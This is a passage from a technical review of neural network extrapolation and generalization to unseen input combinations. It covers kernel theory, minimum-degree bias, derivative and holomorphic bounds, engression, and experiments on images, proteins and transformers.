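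where S is the salience of a single component. At S = 0.4, p = 3 gives 0.86. The formula doesn't depend on whether the test values lie inside or outside the range of those p values.

A purely additive representation has no leak, but it can't fit any training example that breaks the additive rule. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) analyses this trade-off for rankings with exceptions. Additive representations generalize but don't learn the exceptions, representations of whole pairs only memorize, and some mixtures generalize and learn the exceptions.

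The other failure Lippl and Stachenfeld describe is shortcut bias. In their test, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. The hardest version leaves out of training every combination in which feature 1 points to category 2 and feature 2 to category 1. The context alone then predicts two thirds of the training answers. Each kernel model got either all the omitted cases right or all of them wrong, depending on its saliences.

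A smaller version shows why the result is all or nothing. Let the context c and the features u₁ and u₂ each be −1 or 1, with answer u₁ if c = 1 and u₂ if c = −1. Training omits u₁ = −1 with u₂ = 1. The correct rule uses the products cu₁ and cu₂. The shortcut moves weight to c alone and to the triple product cu₁u₂, which corrects the training examples where the context is misleading. If p_k is the cost of a squared coefficient on a product of k features, the regression gets the omitted cases right exactly when

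p₁ + p₃ > 2p₂.

If the inequality is reversed, it gets all of them wrong. A representation that encodes pairs weakly makes p₂ large and so favours the shortcut.

### Tests on deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits, and residual networks and Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 pictures, with each picture's class serving as a component. On the addition task, predictions for new combinations were proportionally too small, as the theory predicts. They were closer to the correct sums when training covered more combinations and when the pictures were further apart, which makes a convolutional network encode them more separately. On the context task, networks did better than chance on the two easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest.

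The agreement is only qualitative. The convolutional networks' kernel changed substantially during training, so they were not in the kernel regime, and the size of the shrinkage did not follow the formula. Fully connected ReLU networks followed it even less closely. The formula predicts shrinkage both when training combines −4 and 4 with every value and when it combines −2 and 2 with every value. In the first case, the networks added new pairs perfectly, and in the second, they were perfect only on pairs with values between −2 and 2.

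Feature learning also lets networks solve the sameness task. Networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units failed when they started from large weights, which keeps them in the kernel regime, and succeeded when they started from tiny ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld attribute the success to a bias toward small weights, which favours reusing one hidden unit for several overlapping pairs. A unit that responds to (A,B) and (B,C) then also responds to (A,C). Consistent with this, the trained units had identical weights for items in the same group. A convolutional network failed at the task when two digits lay on top of each other and improved as the digits moved apart.

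Networks outside the kernel regime can fail to combine features in new ways even when their inputs represent each feature separately, as *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports.

### The lowest-degree fit

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study functions of d bits, each −1 or 1, when training covers only part of the input space. Any such function is a sum of products of bits with coefficients, and the degree of a product is the number of bits in it. Suppose the true function is x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ is always 1 in training. The data then fit x₂x₃ equally well, and so does every mixture

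(1 − α)x₂x₃ + αx₁x₂x₃.

Researchers have found that several kinds of network learn approximately the lowest-degree fit, here x₂x₃, which has the wrong sign whenever x₁ = −1. More precisely, the minimum-degree fit is the only function that matches the training data with the smallest possible sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, then at the next highest, and so on.

The minimum-degree fit can also give values of the wrong size. The majority of three votes is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. If voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training, the minimum-degree fit is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2. When both do vote −1, the majority is −1, but the fit gives 1 if x₃ = 1 and −3 if x₃ = −1. For the product of ten bits, with training inputs limited to at most five −1s, Abbe and colleagues' theorem implies that the minimum-degree fit has a mean squared error above 15,000.

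They prove the bias for three kinds of model:

- Infinitely wide networks with random, fixed hidden weights and trained output weights. The target must depend on a fixed number of bits while d grows, and the activation function must meet a condition that ReLU fails.
- Diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, when one bit is frozen in training and the initial weights are small.
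- Two-layer fully connected linear networks with a frozen bit and small initial weights, provided the output weights start out larger than the first layer's.

In the linear models, the only choice is between the frozen bit and a constant. The result for random hidden weights covers more functions, and it depends on how heavily each one is penalized, as in the two-feature example. A random hidden unit contains a given product of k bits with a squared coefficient of order d^(−k), so the penalty on a squared coefficient for that product is about d^k. If the penalties were exactly 1, d and d² for products of zero, one and two bits, the prediction for (1,1) in the three-rule example would be 2(d − 1)/(d + 1). That is 1.75 for 15 bits and 1.98 for 200, approaching the 2 that addition gives.

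The evidence for transformers is experimental. With 15 input bits, transformers with bidirectional attention came very close to the minimum-degree fit on three functions. One was x₀x₁, trained without inputs where x₀ = x₁ = −1. This is the three-rule example in another coding, and the transformers learned roughly x₀ + x₁ − 1.

### Exceptions

A model with ReLU units and random hidden weights can represent a product of three bits about as easily as a product of four. Abbe and colleagues trained such a model on a function containing x₀x₃x₄x₅, with x₀ fixed at 1. The model gave equal coefficients to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅, so the two terms cancel when x₀ = −1.

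The bias toward lower-degree fits also weakens when the input has few irrelevant bits. A transformer trained on the product of four bits, with one held fixed during training, almost recovered the true function when the input had only those four bits. When the input had a few more bits, it learned the lower-degree fit. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers kept part of the higher-degree term, and large learning rates could increase that part.

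Transformers with causal attention, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones, gave mixed results. Abbe and colleagues tested them on eight placements of a two-bit product with one bit frozen. Without position information, the coefficient α on the true product was about 0.5 for two of the placements and at most 0.15 for the others. With position information, it did not exceed 0.17 for any placement.

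Designers can correct the bias when they know something about the target. When the target was a sum of 15 three-bit products with a cyclic symmetry, penalizing the transformer for outputs that changed when the bits were reordered lowered its error from 8.14 to 0.95.

### Do the two accounts agree on what is simple?

For binary features, they mostly give the same order. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernels, the penalty on a product depends on the total salience of the combinations that contain all its factors. If no salience is negative, adding a factor can't lower the penalty.

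The accounts differ in how quickly the penalty grows with degree. When the number of bits, d, is large, each extra factor multiplies the penalty by about d, so the memorization leak disappears. The penalties d, d² and d³ also satisfy p₁ + p₃ > 2p₂, so the network generalizes correctly on the smaller context task. With only a few features, the penalties differ moderately, and both the leak and the shortcut can occur. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore describe the earlier result as the limit of infinitely many components, while theirs holds for finite numbers.

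Degree also depends on how the inputs are coded. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) extends the result to inputs that can take more than two values. Models with random hidden weights still learn the minimum-degree fit if the values are coded as roots of unity (evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane), but these models and transformers may not if the values are coded as integers.

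*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) measures simplicity differently, proposing that transformers favour functions with short programs in RASP-L, a small language for describing computations natural to a transformer. This preference may explain why, in a case Abbe and colleagues discuss, transformers trained on the AND of all their input bits did not learn the minimum-degree fit. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that having such a short program makes a task easy to learn.

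*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a more complex function is justified only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the function. More data can therefore justify a more complex function. Depending on the task, the additional data may rule out a shortcut or lead the network to rely on a complex cue that is unreliable elsewhere.

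*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialized transformers are biased toward functions with low sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to an input that change the output. It also predicts that FIRST, which returns the first bit, should be effectively unlearnable for sufficiently long inputs. FIRST has degree 1, so it is among the simplest functions by the minimum-degree measure.

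## How far beyond the data can a correct prediction be guaranteed?

A preference for simple functions helps only if the true function is simple in the same sense. One can also assume a limit on how fast the true function can change, then work out how closely the training data determine its value at a given distance from them.

The most basic limit of this kind is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the function never changes by more than L per unit of distance. If a noise-free training example has output y, the true value at distance d from it lies between y − Ld and y + Ld. The true value therefore lies in the overlap of the intervals from all the training examples. Narrowing this overlap requires a further assumption, because its upper and lower ends, as functions of the input, both fit the data and have Lipschitz constant L.

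The sine function has Lipschitz constant L = 1. If the data stop at π, where the sine is 0, its value half a unit further on must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. More than one unit past π, the guaranteed interval is wider than the sine's whole range of −1 to 1.

### Bounds on higher derivatives

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, don't need to know L in advance. They assume that, for some order q, the q-th derivative in each direction is no more extreme anywhere than it is within the training support. Taylor's theorem then bounds the function outside. At distance d from a point x₀ in the support,

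f(x₀ + d) = f(x₀) + f′(x₀)d + … + f⁽q⁻¹⁾(x₀)·d^(q−1)/(q−1)! + R,

where the remainder R lies between the smallest and the largest q-th derivative in the support, each multiplied by d^q/q!. They do this from every x₀ in the support and keep the tightest bounds.

All derivatives of the sine lie between −1 and 1, so with data from −π to π its value is uncertain by at most ±d^q/q!:

| Distance past π | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 4 | q = 10 |
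|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.003 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| π | 3.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.03 |
| 2π | 6.3 | 19.7 | 64.9 | 26.4 |

Higher orders help close to the data. Further out they make the bounds worse until q is well above d.

These figures assume we know the derivatives at the edge exactly. An error of δ in the k-th derivative shifts the prediction by δ·d^k/k!. The degree-9 polynomial that approximates the sine also satisfies the assumption for q = 10, but it moves far from the sine beyond the window.

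The assumption can also be false for one order of derivative and true for another. For x² with data from −1 to 2, the slope runs from −2 to 4, so the first-order bounds at x = 10 are −12 and 36, but the true value is 100. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the second-order bounds both equal 100.

Pfister and Bühlmann combine the bounds with ordinary estimates, such as those of a random forest, to get confidence intervals that widen outside the data. They also prove that the midpoint of the bounds minimizes the worst-case squared prediction error. As stated, the result doesn't limit the noise outside the support, so every prediction there has infinite worst-case error. It becomes meaningful there once we limit the noise.

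Dividing the gap between the bounds by the standard deviation of the noise gives an extrapolation score. For the sine with noise of 0.1, the second-order score half a unit past the data is 2.5, so the uncertainty from extrapolating is 2.5 times the noise. The score depends on the function as well as on distance. If the output does not depend on one of the inputs, the score stays at zero however far that input moves.

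According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a method by Buriticá and Engelke (2024) controls the relative error beyond the data's range, but only up to a point set by the sample size. The guarantee requires conditions on the function and on how often extreme inputs and noise occur.

### Holomorphic functions

A holomorphic function is a differentiable function of a complex variable. Near every point it equals its Taylor series, so two holomorphic functions that agree on an interval agree throughout any connected region around it where both are defined. *ANGLE* (2026), a method for predicting angles, relies on this fact for its extrapolation guarantee. But real data are finite and contain errors, and extrapolation magnifies those errors.

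Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, work out how far one can go before this magnification becomes too large. With one input and data from −1 to 1, they draw on earlier work about Bernstein ellipses. These are ellipses in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, labelled by the sum ρ of their half-axes. The ellipse that crosses the real line at ω has ρ = ζ(ω), where

ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1).

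If the function is holomorphic and bounded inside the ellipse with parameter ρ, a polynomial of degree n has an error of roughly (ζ(ω)/ρ)ⁿ at ω, and it magnifies errors in the data by roughly ζ(ω)ⁿ. Raising the degree reduces the approximation error but magnifies the data errors more. If the data errors have size χ, the best degree gives an error of about χ^(1 − log ζ(ω)/log ρ).

For example, 1/(x + 3) is holomorphic except at −3, so ρ can be almost ζ(3) = 5.83. If the data errors are one in a million, the error is about 0.002 at ω = 1.5, 0.03 at ω = 2 and 0.2 at ω = 2.5, ignoring constants and a factor of n, and all accuracy is lost at ω = 3.

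The main theorem concerns functions of many inputs, even infinitely many. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, and a test input may have xᵢ anywhere between −ωᵢ and ωᵢ. A number bᵢ for each coordinate describes how rough the function is in that coordinate, and ε is a budget. The function must be holomorphic, with absolute value at most 1, on every product of Bernstein ellipses that satisfies

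Σᵢ bᵢ·(reachᵢ − 1) ≤ ε,

where reachᵢ is the point at which the i-th ellipse crosses the real line. A small bᵢ therefore means that the function stays smooth far out along xᵢ. For some p between 0 and 1, the test region must also satisfy

Σᵢ bᵢ·(ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p−1) − 1) < ε,

and the terms bᵢ·ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p−1) must shrink fast enough as i grows. Then there is a family of polynomials such that, with high probability, the least-squares fit to m examples has an error of at most a constant times

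C·(m/log⁴m)^(1−1/p) + ‖e‖/log²m

everywhere in the test region, where e lists the errors in the training outputs and C does not depend on m.

A smaller p gives faster convergence but a smaller region. One of the test functions has 32 inputs and is holomorphic as long as every coordinate stays below 3 in absolute value. If all the ωᵢ are equal, the theorem guarantees an error that shrinks like 1/m, up to logarithms, only for ω below 1.036. For a rate of 1/√m, the limit is 1.08, and beyond 1.343 the theorem guarantees no convergence. In the experiments, polynomial fits still converged at 1.6 and 1.8, so the theorem's condition is probably stricter than necessary.

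The region can be much wider in coordinates that matter less. If bᵢ is a small enough multiple of i⁻³ and ωᵢ = √i, the hundredth coordinate may reach ten times its training range. The error then shrinks almost as fast as m^(−0.75), compared with almost as fast as m^(−2) inside the training range.

The guarantee bounds the largest error in the test region, so it holds for any distribution of test inputs within that region. The proof takes the largest difference that two candidate models can have on the test region and divides it by their root-mean-square difference on the training distribution. This ratio is infinite for unrestricted ReLU networks, because one extra hidden unit can change the output at a test input without changing it anywhere in the data. For the proof's polynomials with k terms, it is at most √k. More familiar bounds add a penalty for the distance between the training and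 test distributions, and that penalty doesn't shrink with more data.

Noise also limits how much more data can help here. If every training output is off by χ, the second term of the bound grows roughly like χ√m. When p = 1/2, the best m leaves an error proportional to χ^(2/3), so data errors of 10⁻⁶ can become errors of about 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants.

Adcock and colleagues prove the same bound for tanh networks built to imitate the polynomials. The hidden weights of these networks may take only certain values, and building them requires knowing the ωᵢ in advance. Another theorem covers operators, which take functions as inputs and produce functions as outputs, such as the map from a fluid's initial state to its later flow. Here the coordinates are the amplitudes of the waves that make up the input function, and rougher inputs have larger amplitudes at high frequencies. A model trained only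 on smooth inputs can then be accurate on rough ones if the operator is insensitive enough to high frequencies.

Ordinary networks did extrapolate in the experiments. Adcock and colleagues trained tanh networks with 15 layers of 150 units on a six-input formula for an electrical circuit. With m training samples, the error shrank like m^(−0.4) within the training range, so halving it takes about 6 times as much data. When the test range was 1.3 times as wide, the error shrank like m^(−0.19), so halving it takes about 38 times as much. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, and explaining their performance remains an open problem.

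### Noise that shifts the input

*Engression*, by Shen and Meinshausen, assumes that noise is added to the input before the function g is applied, so Y = g(X + η). Examples near the edge of the data then contain values of g from beyond it. In the usual model, Y = g(X) + η, the noise is added after g is applied, so the outputs contain values of g only from within the support.

Suppose X runs from 0 to 2, g(x) = x³, and η is uniform between −1 and 1. The median output at X = 2 is 8. At X = 1.5, the value 8 is the 75th percentile of the outputs, so the 75th percentile of the noise must be 0.5. The 75th percentile of the outputs at X = 2 is 15.625, which must be g(2.5). The same steps recover g up to x = 3, the largest value X + η can take. This works only if g is strictly increasing and the noise has the same distribution at every X.

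More noise therefore allows farther extrapolation. Normally distributed noise sets no sharp limit, but only about one in 740 examples at the edge provides information about g more than three standard deviations beyond that edge.

An ordinary regression learns only the mean of Y and discards this information. Shen and Meinshausen instead train a network that takes x and random numbers as input and reproduces the whole distribution of Y. Their analysis of quadratic models shows that if the noise actually enters after g, the method extrapolates linearly.

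The same idea can help with unseen combinations of inputs. On the coordinate axes, where only one input varies at a time, an additive function can match the averages of e^(x₁+x₂) exactly, so those averages aren't enough to identify the interaction. But if there is noise inside the exponential, the distribution of outputs also contains information about the exponential's shape. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) develops identifiability results for models of this kind when the training data lie only on the axes and the test inputs cover the full range of combinations.

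### Changes that leave the label alone

Kong and colleagues use a causal model in which an image's label depends on an invariant part c and not on a changing part s. In this model, distance from the training data matters only when s can change much of the image. Their method looks for training images with the same c as the new image and copies their label. The model allows c and s to be correlated in training, so every camel in the training images may be in a desert.

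A Lipschitz argument shows why distance matters in that case. Suppose training images of different classes are at least G apart, and an image changes by at most L per unit of s. Then a new image at distance d beyond the training range is within Ld of some training image of its own class and at least G − Ld from every training image of another class. The nearest training image therefore has the right label if d is less than G/(2L).

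### A well-behaved network exists

Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, prove that ReLU networks can be as regular as the function they approximate. For a target on the unit cube with Lipschitz constant L, they construct a ReLU network with the same constant that matches the target on a grid with spacing 1/n. If the target keeps that constant everywhere, the network's error at distance t from the cube is at most

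L·(d/(2n) + t),

where d is now the number of inputs and distances are sums of coordinate differences.

Their Corollary 5.2 is more general but needs correcting. Its error bound depends only on the target's behaviour inside the cube, and the bound's second term stops growing once t exceeds d. The function f(x) = x is a counterexample. The corollary's network can vary by at most 1 in total, so at x = 100 it is wrong by at least 98, while the stated bound is about 1.

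The theorem is about a network that Hong and Kratsios build from the target's values on the grid, not a trained one. Only the network's last layer depends on those values. With ten inputs and n = 10, their upper bound on its width is about two trillion units. Many other ReLU networks match the same grid values and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. With one input, Hong and Kratsios's network is constant beyond the outermost points, while trained ReLU networks usually continue in a sloping line. Hanin's minimum-norm interpolants do have a Lipschitz constant no larger than the target's, but this is proved only for one input and noise-free outputs.

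### Can training data test the assumptions?

Training data can contradict some of these assumptions but cannot confirm that any of them hold outside the support. For example, the steepest slope between two noise-free examples gives a lower bound on L, but no number of examples gives an upper bound.

Holding back the outermost data gives a rough test of the derivative assumption. Suppose the data for x² run from −1 to 2 and we hide the part between 1 and 2. The first-order bound from the remaining data allows at most 3 at x = 2, where the true value is 4, so the first-order assumption fails the test. The second-order assumption passes. But the result may not carry over to the full data. The sine satisfies the assumption for every order when the data run from −π to π, yet it fails the first-order test if we keep only the data between −1 and 1, because the bounds then require a value of about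 2 or more at π, where the sine is 0. The test also gives the same results for the sine as for a function that follows it up to π and then continues in a straight line, even though that function breaks the assumption for q = 3 and above.

No finite data set can show that a function isn't holomorphic, because some polynomial passes through any finite set of points with distinct inputs, and every polynomial is holomorphic. The theorem's stronger condition, with a fixed budget and a maximum of 1, rules out some data. But that condition concerns the function's size at complex inputs, where there are no measurements.

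The model behind engression can be tested within the data. It requires that some increasing transformation of Y leave noise with the same distribution at every X, so a curved g with equally spread outputs everywhere would refute it. Only data from larger X can show whether the noise keeps that distribution there. The same limit applies to Kong and colleagues' assumption that the label does not depend on s.

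Information from outside the training data can help. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) starts from an anchor, a function whose error beyond the data has a known upper bound, for instance because it comes from a physical law. Replacing a fitted function with the nearest function whose distance from the anchor is within that bound cannot increase the error beyond the data.

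## Do large trained networks behave as the theorems say?

The guarantees in the last section depend on assumptions about the true function. The theorems about what networks do by default assume idealized networks and training, and networks in everyday use do not meet most of these assumptions.

| Assumption in the proofs | Usual practice |
|---|---|
| Infinitely wide layers | Finite layers |
| Internal features stay as they were at the random start | Training changes the features |
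| Squared loss, infinitesimal steps, a perfect fit | Other losses, random batches of examples, optimizers such as Adam |
| Fully connected layers | Convolutions, attention, normalization |
| Few input coordinates, which can grow without limit | Thousands of coordinates with a fixed range, such as pixels, or words from a fixed list |

The theorems need different assumptions. A convolutional network with ReLU units is still piecewise linear, so its output eventually becomes linear along every ray, however the network was trained. Attention multiplies activations together, so this argument doesn't cover transformers. The 1/t rate and the formulas for the limiting slopes and values require the kernel regime. In tests close to the theorems' setting, small networks with up to eight inputs followed the linear prediction closely, and the outputs of small networks with layer normalization levelled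 off as predicted.

### A formula without infinite width

One result survives without several of these assumptions. Domingos showed in 2020 that if gradient descent with infinitesimal steps trains any differentiable model on N examples, its output at x is

f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ Kₜ(x, xₙ)·ℓ′ₙ(t) dt.

Here f₀ is the function before training, Kₜ is the tangent kernel K at time t, and ℓ′ₙ(t) is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the output. The formula holds for networks of finite width, for losses other than squared error, and when the kernel changes during training. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend it to training on random batches. For several common optimizers, the expected output follows a similar formula, with an error proportional to the learning rate. For Adam, the error is proportional to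 the square root of the learning rate. Their smoothness assumption excludes ReLU units.

The formula is general because Kₜ depends on the whole training run. Nobody can compute Kₜ without training the network, and it doesn't depend on distance in a simple way that would let us derive a final slope. The formula does imply that if the gradient at x is at right angles to the gradients at all the training examples throughout training, the output at x stays at its starting value. This is why the small network in the first example still gave 0 at x = −3.

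Guo and colleagues also prove that when training with squared error has converged, the remaining error lies almost entirely in functions that the final kernel cannot represent. They measure this error on the training distribution, so the theorem does not bound error elsewhere. In their experiments, gaps in the rank of the gradient features accompanied failures to extrapolate. They also describe earlier work by Courtois and colleagues, whose networks extrapolated perfectly in simple cases but, in harder tasks, not to samples very different from the training set.

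### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested finite networks with thousands of input coordinates. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually drifted towards a constant, which was close to the constant that minimizes the average training loss. For squared error, the minimizing constant is the average training output. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training labels, and for a network that predicts a normal distribution, it is the mean and spread of all the training outputs.

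They used eight datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | Corrupted versions |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| Product images of furniture | Clip art, artwork and photographs |
| Two collections, of living and non-living things | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Images of skin lesions | Patients from other countries |
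| Faces | Blurred faces |

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart, and 1 means it always can. They then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the best constant prediction. This distance tended to shrink as the score rose. The trend appeared for cross-entropy, squared error and the normal-distribution loss, and for convolutional networks and a transformer, DistilBERT. The paper shows the trend in plots and gives few numbers.

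Shrinking outputs can't be the whole explanation for these results. They might explain the classification results, because a classifier's probabilities become equal when its scores shrink to zero. But the networks that predict a normal distribution predicted a larger spread on unfamiliar inputs.

The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because the test set contained only reviews that the network had misclassified, and classifiers tend to be less confident about their mistakes even on familiar data. The drift can also be far from complete. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained to be unsure about noise was still far more confident on CIFAR-100 pictures than the best constant guess would be.

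### Why the signal fades

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the weights contributing less to the output when an input is unfamiliar. Each layer multiplies its incoming activations by a weight matrix and adds biases. After training, the weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions, and the activations of familiar inputs lie mostly along them. The activations of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so the product is smaller. This effect builds up over later layers until the output depends mostly on the biases. When the researchers set the activations near the end of the network to zero, the output was close to the best constant. They saw the same pattern in a larger ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither, so normalization doesn't seem to be the cause.

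Their theorem covers part of this mechanism for deep ReLU networks without biases, trained as two-class classifiers on inputs of length at most 1. If such a network is deep and wide enough, training leads to weight matrices that each pass on little more than one direction. If the activations of unfamiliar inputs at some layer have an average size of at most ε along that layer's direction, the average size of the output is at most about C₀·(ε + r), where r depends on the depth and a constant but not on ε.

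If the constant is fixed, r does not go to zero as the network gets deeper, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a small output even when ε = 0. Also, Kang and colleagues only hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs miss the special direction.

Another proposition shows that, in networks with a final bias, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (each +1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias is therefore only weakly linked to the best constant. For example, if 90% of all the labels are +1, the best constant for the paper's loss is ½·ln 9, or about 1.10, but the bias is 0 if the closest examples are half +1 and half −1.

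Whether this drift is useful depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues gave a network a reward of 1 for naming the right class for a CIFAR-10 picture, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5. A network that predicts rewards therefore drifts towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and theirs abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier's best constant prediction does not favour abstaining, and the classifier almost never abstained. On four datasets, the reward-predicting network's lead in reward over the classifier grew with the shift.

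### Changing direction and changing length

This can fit with a ReLU network's linear growth because Kang and colleagues mostly changed the direction of the input, while Xu and colleagues moved the input farther from the origin along a fixed direction.

Suppose a trained network computes

f(x) = b + a·max(0, w·x),

where w has length 1, and the typical training input also has length 1 and points roughly along w. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. A random direction in that many dimensions typically has a w·x of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, so the network's output is within about 2% of a from the constant b. If we multiply the same input by 55, the second term is back to its usual size, and if we multiply it by 5,500, it is a hundred times that size. The function is a straight line along the ray throughout, but its slope is so small that it hardly rises while the pixel values stay in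 their permitted range.

This agrees with the experiment in which Hein and colleagues had to scale up noise images before networks became nearly certain about them.

Both effects also occur in the kernel regime. Let n training inputs of length 1 all be at right angles to one another, and let the new input v, also of length 1, be at right angles to all of them. Random directions in a high-dimensional space come close to this. Without biases, the kernel is 1 for an input paired with itself and 1/(2π) for any other pair, so the prediction is

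f(v) = (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 2π − 1).

With 1,000 examples whose outputs average 3, this gives 2.98, which is close to the best constant prediction. But f(tv) = t·f(v), so for an input 100 times as long, the prediction is 298.

Ziomek and colleagues prove that networks without layer normalization can produce unbounded outputs, using a training set in which every pair of inputs forms an angle below 90 degrees. They expect such training sets to be very rare in very high dimensions, because most pairs there form angles close to 90 degrees. They also suggest that the kernel is almost constant when inputs have many coordinates and aren't too long, which would explain the drift to a constant.

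The first argument shows only that this way of guaranteeing growth rarely applies. Networks can grow without those angles. The examples (1, 1) and (−1, −1) point in opposite directions, but the network with biases that learns them still grows on both sides. Those angles are also common in some real data. Raw pixel values are never negative, so no two photographs form an angle above 90 degrees unless preprocessing subtracts the average value, as it usually does.

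The second argument needs an extra condition, because a nearly constant kernel can still give varying predictions. For inputs between −1 and 1, the kernel K(x, x′) = 1 + 0.001·xx′ stays between 0.999 and 1.001, yet kernel regression on the same two examples returns exactly f(x) = x. For the prediction to be constant, the small differences in the kernel must also be about the same for every training example, as they are in the right-angle case.

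### Inputs that excite the network

Kang and colleagues found two cases in which predictions moved away from the best constant. In one, they used adversarial images, which are altered slightly to increase a classifier's error. Adversarial images of handwritten digits produced larger activations than ordinary images of digits, probably because the alterations push them towards directions the weights respond to.

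In the other case, adding more impulse noise to faces moved the predictions further from the constant and raised the predicted ages. Blurring the same faces had the opposite effect. Kang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. In both cases the inputs were unfamiliar but probably still had a lot of what the network responds to.

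Inputs chosen to maximize a network's output are likely to be of this kind. Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) tested such a search in the laboratory in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, with Freschlin as first author). They trained networks on variants of a small protein, GB1, that had one or two mutations, to predict how well variants bind to an antibody.

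The researchers first trained 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks agreed closely on variants with up to two mutations but diverged increasingly beyond that, and some predictions were too extreme to be plausible. A protein of fixed length has finitely many variants, so inputs can't move along a ray to infinity, but the predictions did not level off at a constant value.

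The researchers then searched for sequences with high predicted binding at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. Each of the eight models produced 41 designs at each number of mutations, and the researchers tested all 1,968 in yeast cells. At 5 and 10 mutations, nearly all the designs from the linear and fully connected models bound more strongly than the original protein. Few of the 10-mutation designs from individual convolutional and graph networks did. Beyond 10 mutations, most designs from every model failed to bind.

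The linear model is additive, with one number for each amino acid at each position, and nearly every individual mutation occurred in training. So if binding were exactly additive, the guarantee for unseen combinations would cover all the designs. The results suggest additivity is a good approximation for 5 to 10 mutations that are each beneficial, but not for many more.

The models ranked differently on variants closer to the training data. On variants with up to four mutations, at positions known to interact strongly, the linear model did worst, and the graph network was best at finding the strongest four-mutation variants. Choosing a model by testing on held-out variants would therefore have favoured the wrong one for designing variants with 10 mutations. Taking the median or the 5th percentile of the 100 convolutional networks' predictions gave designs about as good as those from the simpler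 models, so much of the individual networks' failure came from their random starting weights.

### Curves and physical laws

Dakhmouche and Gorji contrast neural networks with physical laws such as the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe both smooth and turbulent fluid flow. A network trained only on smooth flow does badly on turbulent flow. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side of its data. The paper's summary of the theorem places this behavior at the border of the training range, but the proof covers only the limit far from the data. A sigmoid unit with an input weight of 0.01 comes within 1% of its final value only about 460 units of x past its midpoint.

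The table compares mean squared errors beyond the training range for a standard sigmoid network and a sum of smaller networks of different depths.

| Target | Standard network | Sum of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

Always guessing 0 for a sine between −1 and 1 gives an error of at most 1, so the standard network did worse than that constant guess. The constant it eventually approaches need not be the best one.

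The sum of networks is also a sigmoid network, so it levels off too and can't keep its advantage on the sine at every distance. On electricity data, the sum reduced the error from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest test range but only from 12.18 to 12.04 over the longest.

Dakhmouche and Gorji attribute the standard network's failures to a lack of structural variety in its parts, but their proposition about this doesn't apply to networks because it assumes that one fixed linear differential equation holds for every function the parts can compute. No such equation holds for tanh units with adjustable weights.

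### Transformers

Words can't be scaled up the way numeric inputs can, so tests on language-like tasks mostly measure performance on new kinds of problem and give little evidence about how a network's output grows along a ray. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested transformers that write programs. They were accurate within the training support, but their errors grew as the target programs moved away from it. The paper hypothesizes that a transformer fits a local surface to its training data and extends it into unfamiliar regions, much as a spline would. This resembles what the theorems prove for small ReLU networks, but it is an interpretation of the failures, and nobody has derived it for transformers.

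*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) tested standard models on families of functions whose parameters lay increasingly far outside the training range. The models' outputs levelled off at the edge of that range, and the errors became very large further out, as one would expect when outputs are bounded and the correct answers keep growing. A method that reached the distant tasks in several small steps had between a fifth and half of the standard models' error.

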